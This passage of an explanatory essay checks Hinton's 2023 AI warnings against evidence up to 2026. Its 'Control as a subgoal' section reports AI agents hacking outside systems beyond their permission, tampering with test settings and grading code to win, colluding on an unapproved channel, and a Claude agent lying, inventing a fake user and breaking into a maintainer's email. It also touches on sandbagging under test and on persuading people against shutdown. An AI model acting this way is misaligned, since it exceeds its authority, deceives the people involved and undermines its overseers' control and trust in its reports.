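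Models do much worse at deciding which research is worth doing. For *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton had experienced AI safety researchers score proposals written by a model, discuss their disagreements in pairs, and revise their scores. They kept 92 pairs of proposals in which the scorers were confident and one proposal was clearly ahead. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, picked the researchers' favourite 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another researcher and 50% for guessing. Sarah Wang reran the test with newer models in November. GPT-6.2 Astra scored below chance, and two other new models scored near chance (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, 2026).

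With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points, so the ranking of the models means little. Fable 5 also reached 69% on pairs of proposals that answered different questions, which suggests that the models' difficulty comes partly from how they compare two answers to the same question. A deeper limitation is that *TASTE* treats whatever the experts preferred as the right answer. A model with better judgement than the experts would lose marks whenever it disagreed with them, so the test could never show that AI had overtaken people.

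Still, other tests support the same conclusion. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SoundnessBench*, rebuilt 1,099 machine-learning proposals from conference submissions and compared models' verdicts with the reviewers' scores for soundness. The models approved weak proposals 74% of the time, and telling them to be stricter mostly made them reject good ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard for an employee.

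This pattern arises because learning by trial and error needs a score. A proof checker can score millions of attempts at almost no cost, but it may take a year to find out whether a research proposal was any good. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. So by December 2026, with 22 months to go, AI reasoned better than nearly everyone at finding proofs and at many well-defined programming problems, but not yet at tasks where success is a matter of judgement. Kinniment and colleagues report improvement on hard-to-score tasks too, and Hinton's "may well" looks, if anything, cautious.

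### How well AI persuades, and for how long

Hinton told Pelley that AI systems would be very good at convincing people because they would have learned from every novel ever written and from Machiavelli. He was right that they would be persuasive, but the trials suggest a more ordinary reason.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues), published in *Science* in December 2025, reports experiments in which 76,977 British adults discussed a political issue with one of 19 models. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after. Models told simply to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion 8.3 points more than in a control group, and models told to supply facts and evidence moved it 10.6 points more. Models told to appeal to the listener's moral values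 were less persuasive than those given the simple instruction, as were models told to use deep canvassing, which involves drawing out the other person's own experiences.

Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people fear most, added only 0.4 points. Training with ten times the computing power would add about 1.6. A cheaper method worked better for small models. The researchers trained a second network to predict which of at least 12 draft replies would change the listener's mind most, and sent that reply. This raised a model small enough to run on a laptop from about 6 points to 9, level with a much larger OpenAI model. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

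That study did not include human persuaders for comparison. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that did, with 6,923 people. The debaters in these experiments had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

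| Human persuaders | Points they moved opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Coaching the debaters against the AI that had beaten them did not significantly improve their results. The AI normally replied in under a second with 294 words, while a debater took 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held it to roughly human length and speed, it did exactly as well as the coached debaters. Its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and across all the persuaders, the number of such claims very closely predicted success. Whether the claims were true made little difference, and listeners could hardly tell.

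The AI also persuaded people to give money, though only small amounts. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and professional fundraisers raised it by about 7 pence.

Most of the effect on opinion wore off. In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of it remained after a month. In the 2026 study, AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and neither AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation.

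Hinton claimed more specifically that AI could talk people out of switching it off, and these trials fall well short of showing that. The participants had nothing to lose by changing their minds about a policy. Nobody had told them whether they were talking to a person or a machine, and the machine was not arguing for its own survival. An engineer deciding whether to shut down a system would know that the system was making the arguments and why, could consult colleagues, and could decline to read the messages. Hackenburg and colleagues mention the danger that misaligned systems might sway the people who audit them, but did not test it.

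These findings are only partly reassuring. Of the people who initially opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% for the human groups. The fading also matters less here than in an election, because an argument against shutdown only has to work until the chance to shut the system down has passed, and the system can repeat it next time. A proper test would pay people to switch a system off and let the system argue with them first.

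### Whether warnings distract from present harms

Critics of warnings like Hinton's say that talk of catastrophe distracts from the harm AI already does, such as biased decisions in hiring. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (*PNAS*, 2025). In three survey experiments with 10,800 people, they showed participants news headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, about its present harms, or about its benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but did not reduce their worry about present harms, which was greater to begin with.

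Hoes and Gilardi tested headlines, not the *60 Minutes* broadcast. The broadcast's effect could have been larger, because a headline takes seconds to read, while viewers spent 13 minutes with a famous scientist whom the programme treated with great respect. But the broadcast also mentioned fake news and biased policing, so it is unlikely to have distracted viewers from such problems.

The experiments also cannot show how warnings affect governments and funders, who have limited time and money and may have to choose between risks that a survey respondent can worry about together. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point in its review of the evidence, and cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can leave documented harms less visible. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) looked at policy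 and public debate and found the distraction argument largely unsupported, since attention to present harms had not fallen and in some cases had grown. This is only partly reassuring, because interest in AI as a whole was rising in those years, and attention to present harms might have grown faster without competition from existential risk.

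## What has happened since: radiology, jobs, loss of control and regulation

### Radiology

Hinton's longest record as a forecaster is in radiology. He told Pelley that AI was already comparable with radiologists at reading medical images. In 2016 he had gone much further, telling a Toronto conference that people should stop training radiologists because AI would "completely obviously" do better within five years, or ten at most, a deadline that has now passed. He compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has run off the cliff and not yet looked down, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (2026).

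The 2023 statement was about skill at a task, and the best evidence on that comes from MASAI, a Swedish breast-screening trial. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) reported its final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In one, two radiologists read every mammogram, the standard method. In the other, software assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and marked anything suspicious. The main measure was interval cancers, which are missed at screening and found before the next screening or within two years.

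| Result | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The difference in interval cancers is about 11 women out of some 53,000 in each group, and could easily be due to chance. The true rate with AI could be from 35% lower to 18% higher than without it. ecancer therefore went too far in reporting that AI reduces these later diagnoses by 12%. The trial was designed to show that AI would not make the rate more than 20% worse, and it did show that. Screening with AI also caught a larger share of cancers, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. An earlier analysis found that AI cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

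So Hinton's remark was fair for mammograms, and the trial's interim results came out the same year. But a radiologist still read every scan, so the trial did not test the software alone.

The remark was too broad for medical images in general. Mousa explained in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (2025) that most of these programs look for one condition in one type of scan, and that their accuracy can fall by as much as 20 percentage points at a hospital they were not trained on. Older breast-screening software also did well in early trials, but clinics that adopted it carried out 20% more biopsies and found no more cancer. The MASAI trial deserves more trust because it took place within ordinary screening.

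Hinton's 2016 advice about radiology jobs was wrong. An economist told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% in ten years. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Physicians and Surgeons* lists 28,700 radiologist jobs in 2025 and projects 29,600 in 2035. *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon* (Lohr, 2025) reported that the number of radiologists at the Mayo Clinic, which uses AI throughout its radiology department, had grown by 55% since Hinton's forecast. Hospitals have also kept training radiologists. AuntMinnie (2026) reported that American programmes offered new doctors 1,239 places in diagnostic radiology in 2026, up from 1,129 in 2022, and filled 98% of them.

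Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, says that the San Francisco Bay Area is short about 600 technologists, who take the scans. Hinton's forecast was about the doctors who read them, so this shortage doesn't bear on it.

Mousa cites a 2012 study of three hospitals in which radiologists spent 36% of their time reading scans and the rest on other work, such as supervising scans, advising other doctors and teaching. If AI took over all the reading and each scan still needed the same amount of other work, hospitals would need 64% as many radiologists for the same number of scans. Demand for scans would have to rise by 56% to keep all current radiologists employed. There is a precedent for a rise that large. When hospitals replaced film with digital images, radiologists got through scans much faster, and American use of imaging rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008.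 The 36% figure is old, though, and must be far too low for someone who reads scans from home all day.

Payment and insurance rules also protect radiologists' jobs. Medicare and Medicaid, the American public insurers, pay for a scan only if a doctor does the final reading, and malpractice insurers often refuse to cover diagnoses made by software alone. These rules could change quickly, though the need for someone to talk to the surgeon probably won't. The past decade is therefore better evidence that replacing radiologists is slow than that it will never happen.

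Hinton told Lohr in an email that he had spoken too broadly in 2016, had meant only image analysis, and was wrong about the timing but not the direction. This only partly excuses him, because even if he was thinking only of image analysis, "stop training radiologists" is advice about a career. If American hospitals had followed it, they would have lost more than a thousand new radiologists a year.

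### Jobs

Licensing protects radiologists' jobs, so radiology is a poor guide to what happens in jobs without that protection. Hinton warned Pelley that a whole class of people could lose their jobs, and economists have since looked for signs of this in payroll records.

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records of millions of American workers up to June 2026 and found no widespread displacement across the economy. But among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. The gap for young workers has widened steadily since the researchers first described it in August 2025.

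The 19% is the relative gap in employment between the exposed and less exposed occupations, not the share of these young people who lost their jobs. If employment grew by 10% in the less exposed occupations and fell by 11% in the exposed ones, the gap would be 19%, because 0.89 ÷ 1.10 is about 0.81. The gap could also open without any dismissals if employers hired fewer beginners.

The Banque de France, in *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (October 2026), found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, with no discernible fall in the total number employed. The sizes of the American and French effects can't be compared, because the American figures measure employment while the French ones measure hiring, but both suggest that any harm so far has fallen on people trying to get hired.

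It is much harder to show that AI is the cause. These studies rate how much of each occupation's work AI could do, then compare employment across occupations. Because AI wasn't assigned to occupations at random, other differences between them could explain the results. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, when interest rates were rising and technology companies were ending a hiring boom. Programmers were among the workers most exposed both to AI and to these changes. The first version of the American study allowed for shocks that hit a whole firm, which rules out some of these explanations, but it can't rule out a firm deciding, for reasons unrelated to AI, that it had enough programmers. The age pattern is ambiguous too. AI might be doing the work that juniors used to do, but a firm that wants to shrink for any reason usually starts by not hiring.

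Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had cut hiring, and youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, Head Topics reported in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). Something other than AI was evidently hurting young Canadians' job prospects, and it may have been hurting young Americans' prospects too.

Employers' statements don't settle the question of AI's effect on jobs either. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), from the French Treasury (DG Trésor), says that firms sometimes use AI as a cover for redundancies they are making for other reasons. It concludes that studies cannot yet determine the total effect, because too little time has passed and firms' use of AI is still modest. Genre and Parpais surveyed about 7,000 French firms for the Banque de France in early 2026 and found that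 two-thirds of those with 20 or more employees used generative AI, mainly in support functions. Firms expected a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three years.

Hinton gave Pelley no date and no odds, so none of this refutes him. No whole class of people has lost its work, but if AI explains even half of the 19% gap, it has harmed people who have not yet established careers.

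### Control as a subgoal

Hinton's subgoal argument, which he left out of the broadcast, is that a system would seek control because control, like more computing power or not being switched off, helps with almost any goal. According to Brown, Hinton said in May 2023 that versions of the technology such as ChatGPT could already set their own subgoals.

*'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reports an example that Hinton gave in September 2026. Someone asks an AI to reduce the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent system concludes that the best way is to get rid of people. A really smart one realises that the person can't have intended this, because the request was meant to make the world better for people. Hinton did not find this very comforting, because the smart system also has to care what people intended. At present, he said, the systems'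 main concern is "to achieve whatever goal you give them".

The weak step in the argument is the inference that an AI system will seize control because doing so would be useful. Seizing control takes effort and risks discovery, and most tasks, such as booking a flight, don't require it. The argument is most convincing for hard tasks, where the permitted methods fail and training has rewarded the system for succeeding anyway. Several incidents in 2026 fit this description.

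In July 2026, some of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while the company was testing their hacking skills. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating on an unapproved message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. They seemed to do so mainly to learn how the test was scored. According to OpenAI, whose account Mowshowitz quoted in *AI #195* (2026), five agents also ran commands on the company's own research computers, changed the test's settings and retrieved private grading code. Ma reports that in September OpenAI disclosed more break-ins, some of which happened after it had added safeguards.

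This is good evidence for the subgoal argument on a small scale. Nobody had told the agents to seek access to other people's computers, and they did so because it would help them score well. It is much weaker evidence for a takeover, because they sought the access for a single test and METR did not find that they were after lasting power, though Hinton's argument does not require that they were.

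Anthropic's incidents look more like recklessness. Between July and September 2026, the company disclosed four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. It had told the models they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and continued with the task. It found no attempt at concealment. Anthropic was assessing its own product, and the false information it gave the models makes their mistake easier to excuse. Still, a system that explains away signs of real harm to finish a task is close to what Hinton fears.

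The most worrying case is not among Anthropic's four. It came from a test of Claude by the UK government's AI Security Institute. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI on people's ratings of its answers, described it in Toronto in November. In his account, which Field (2026) reported in *'Sock puppets'*, a Claude agent had submitted malicious code to a public project and "ran into humans as an obstacle". It lied to the person who maintained the project, invented another user to vouch for the code, and broke into the maintainer's email. In this account, the agent deceived the maintainer because he or she stood in its way, not because it was trying to avoid being switched off. The account is second-hand and comes from someone making a case for alarm. If it is accurate, it bears on Hinton's prediction that AI systems will manipulate people, which the persuasion trials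 could test only on volunteers with nothing at stake.

Hinton said on air that one way systems might escape human control was by writing code to modify themselves. The agents in these break-ins instead got out through weaknesses in computers that people had built, and in the OpenAI case by working together. Changing the settings of a test comes nearest to what he described, but it leaves the system itself unchanged. This difference would matter less if the scores were used in training, because a system that changed its scores would then be influencing its own development.

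### The odds

Hinton gave Pelley no probability of a takeover. He has since estimated a 10% to 20% chance that AI will wipe out humanity within decades, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*. Scribner (2026), in *Enough predictions*, describes the same estimate as the chance of "societal collapse", a much milder outcome. This disagreement about what the number measures is a reason to treat it with caution.

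Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, attacked the estimate on Ezra Klein's podcast in September 2026. He said it was "not grounded on science", that coming from a scientist did not make it scientific, and that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong. He also called such predictions hurtful because they might discourage young people from going to college.

Huang is right that the figure is not scientific, and Hinton agrees. As Scribner points out, Hinton had told CNN a month earlier that estimates like his were a "wild guess". There is no set of past civilisations from which to calculate the odds, so there is no evidence for 10% or for a figure near zero.

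Huang's other charge is false. The radiology forecast failed, but AI has learned to find mathematical proofs better than nearly anyone, well before the date Hinton gave Pelley for AI to reason better than people. Hinton replied that people had dismissed rogue agents that learn to talk to one another as science fiction, "and it's all happened". Agents have talked to one another and carried out break-ins, but they have not taken over.

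Hinton also told the *Guardian* that he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific. He said you wouldn't get on a bus if you heard it had a 10% chance of crashing. His argument hardly depends on the 10% figure, since most people would stay off at 1% too. But the comparison only works if the chance is nearer 1% than one in a million, and to show that, Hinton has to rely on the subgoal argument and on incidents like those of 2026.

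The comparison also leaves out what the passengers would lose by staying at home. Missing a bus is a nuisance, but doing without AI would mean giving up medical treatments that Hinton himself expects. A patient with a fatal disease might sensibly accept an operation with a 10% chance of death, but the patient gets to decide, whereas a few companies are deciding about AI for everyone. Huang is closer to Hinton on this than he sounds. Constantin notes that Huang told Klein in the same interview that laboratories that lack control of their AI should not ship it.

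### What governments have done

In his narration, Pelley attributed three remedies to Hinton: experiments to understand AI, government regulation, and a treaty banning military robots. Two days after the broadcast, Hogg (2023), in *Rogue AI will learn to ‘manipulate people’*, wrote that governments appeared to have heard the warnings of Hinton and others, and pointed to an upcoming British summit and the EU's AI Act. The interview can't have prompted the Act, since European executives were already lobbying against it in June.

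Governments have made the most progress on experiments. Britain founded what is now the AI Security Institute around the time of that summit in November 2023, and the United States set up a counterpart. The test that Christiano described suggests that such institutes can find behaviour that companies don't want in their products.

The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024, and its rules for general-purpose models began to apply a year later. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, but they do not need permission to release a model. In the United States, President Biden ordered developers in October 2023 to share their safety tests with the government, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Later that year, California passed a law requiring large developers to publish their safety plans. In September 2026,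 after a briefing for senators, Hinton told reporters that Congress might have only a year left to impose safety measures, as Ma reported. In November, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, according to the Los Angeles Times.

The treaty to ban autonomous weapons is the furthest off. The EU's AI Act exempts military systems. At the United Nations, 166 countries voted in December 2024 for a resolution on autonomous weapons that called for further talks, and Russia was one of three that voted against it. The main negotiations, in Geneva, proceed by consensus, so a single government can block them. Their mandate, which ran to 2026, was to draft elements of a possible agreement, so governments would still have had to negotiate the ban itself even if the talks had fully succeeded.

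Hinton has since become more specific about regulation, which he thinks should be AI's steering wheel rather than its brakes. He wants independent evaluators to test models, and told the *Atlantic* that lawmakers had responded well to a comparison with the Food and Drug Administration, which requires companies to show that a medicine is safe before they can sell it. The comparison helps explain who should have the burden of proof, but it is less useful for testing, because Hinton himself says that chatbots sometimes play dumb when they suspect a test, which a medicine cannot do.

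Approval before release would not have stopped the Hugging Face attack either, because it happened during a test. On 13 October 2026 Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and about 400 other scientists published a letter that addresses this gap. Constantin reported that it calls for a global organisation to set standards for containing AI models capable of hacking and to keep a record of failures. The record may be easier to achieve than the standards. Companies now choose how much to disclose about their own failures, and a common record would let outsiders see how often tests go wrong without waiting for a victim to notice.
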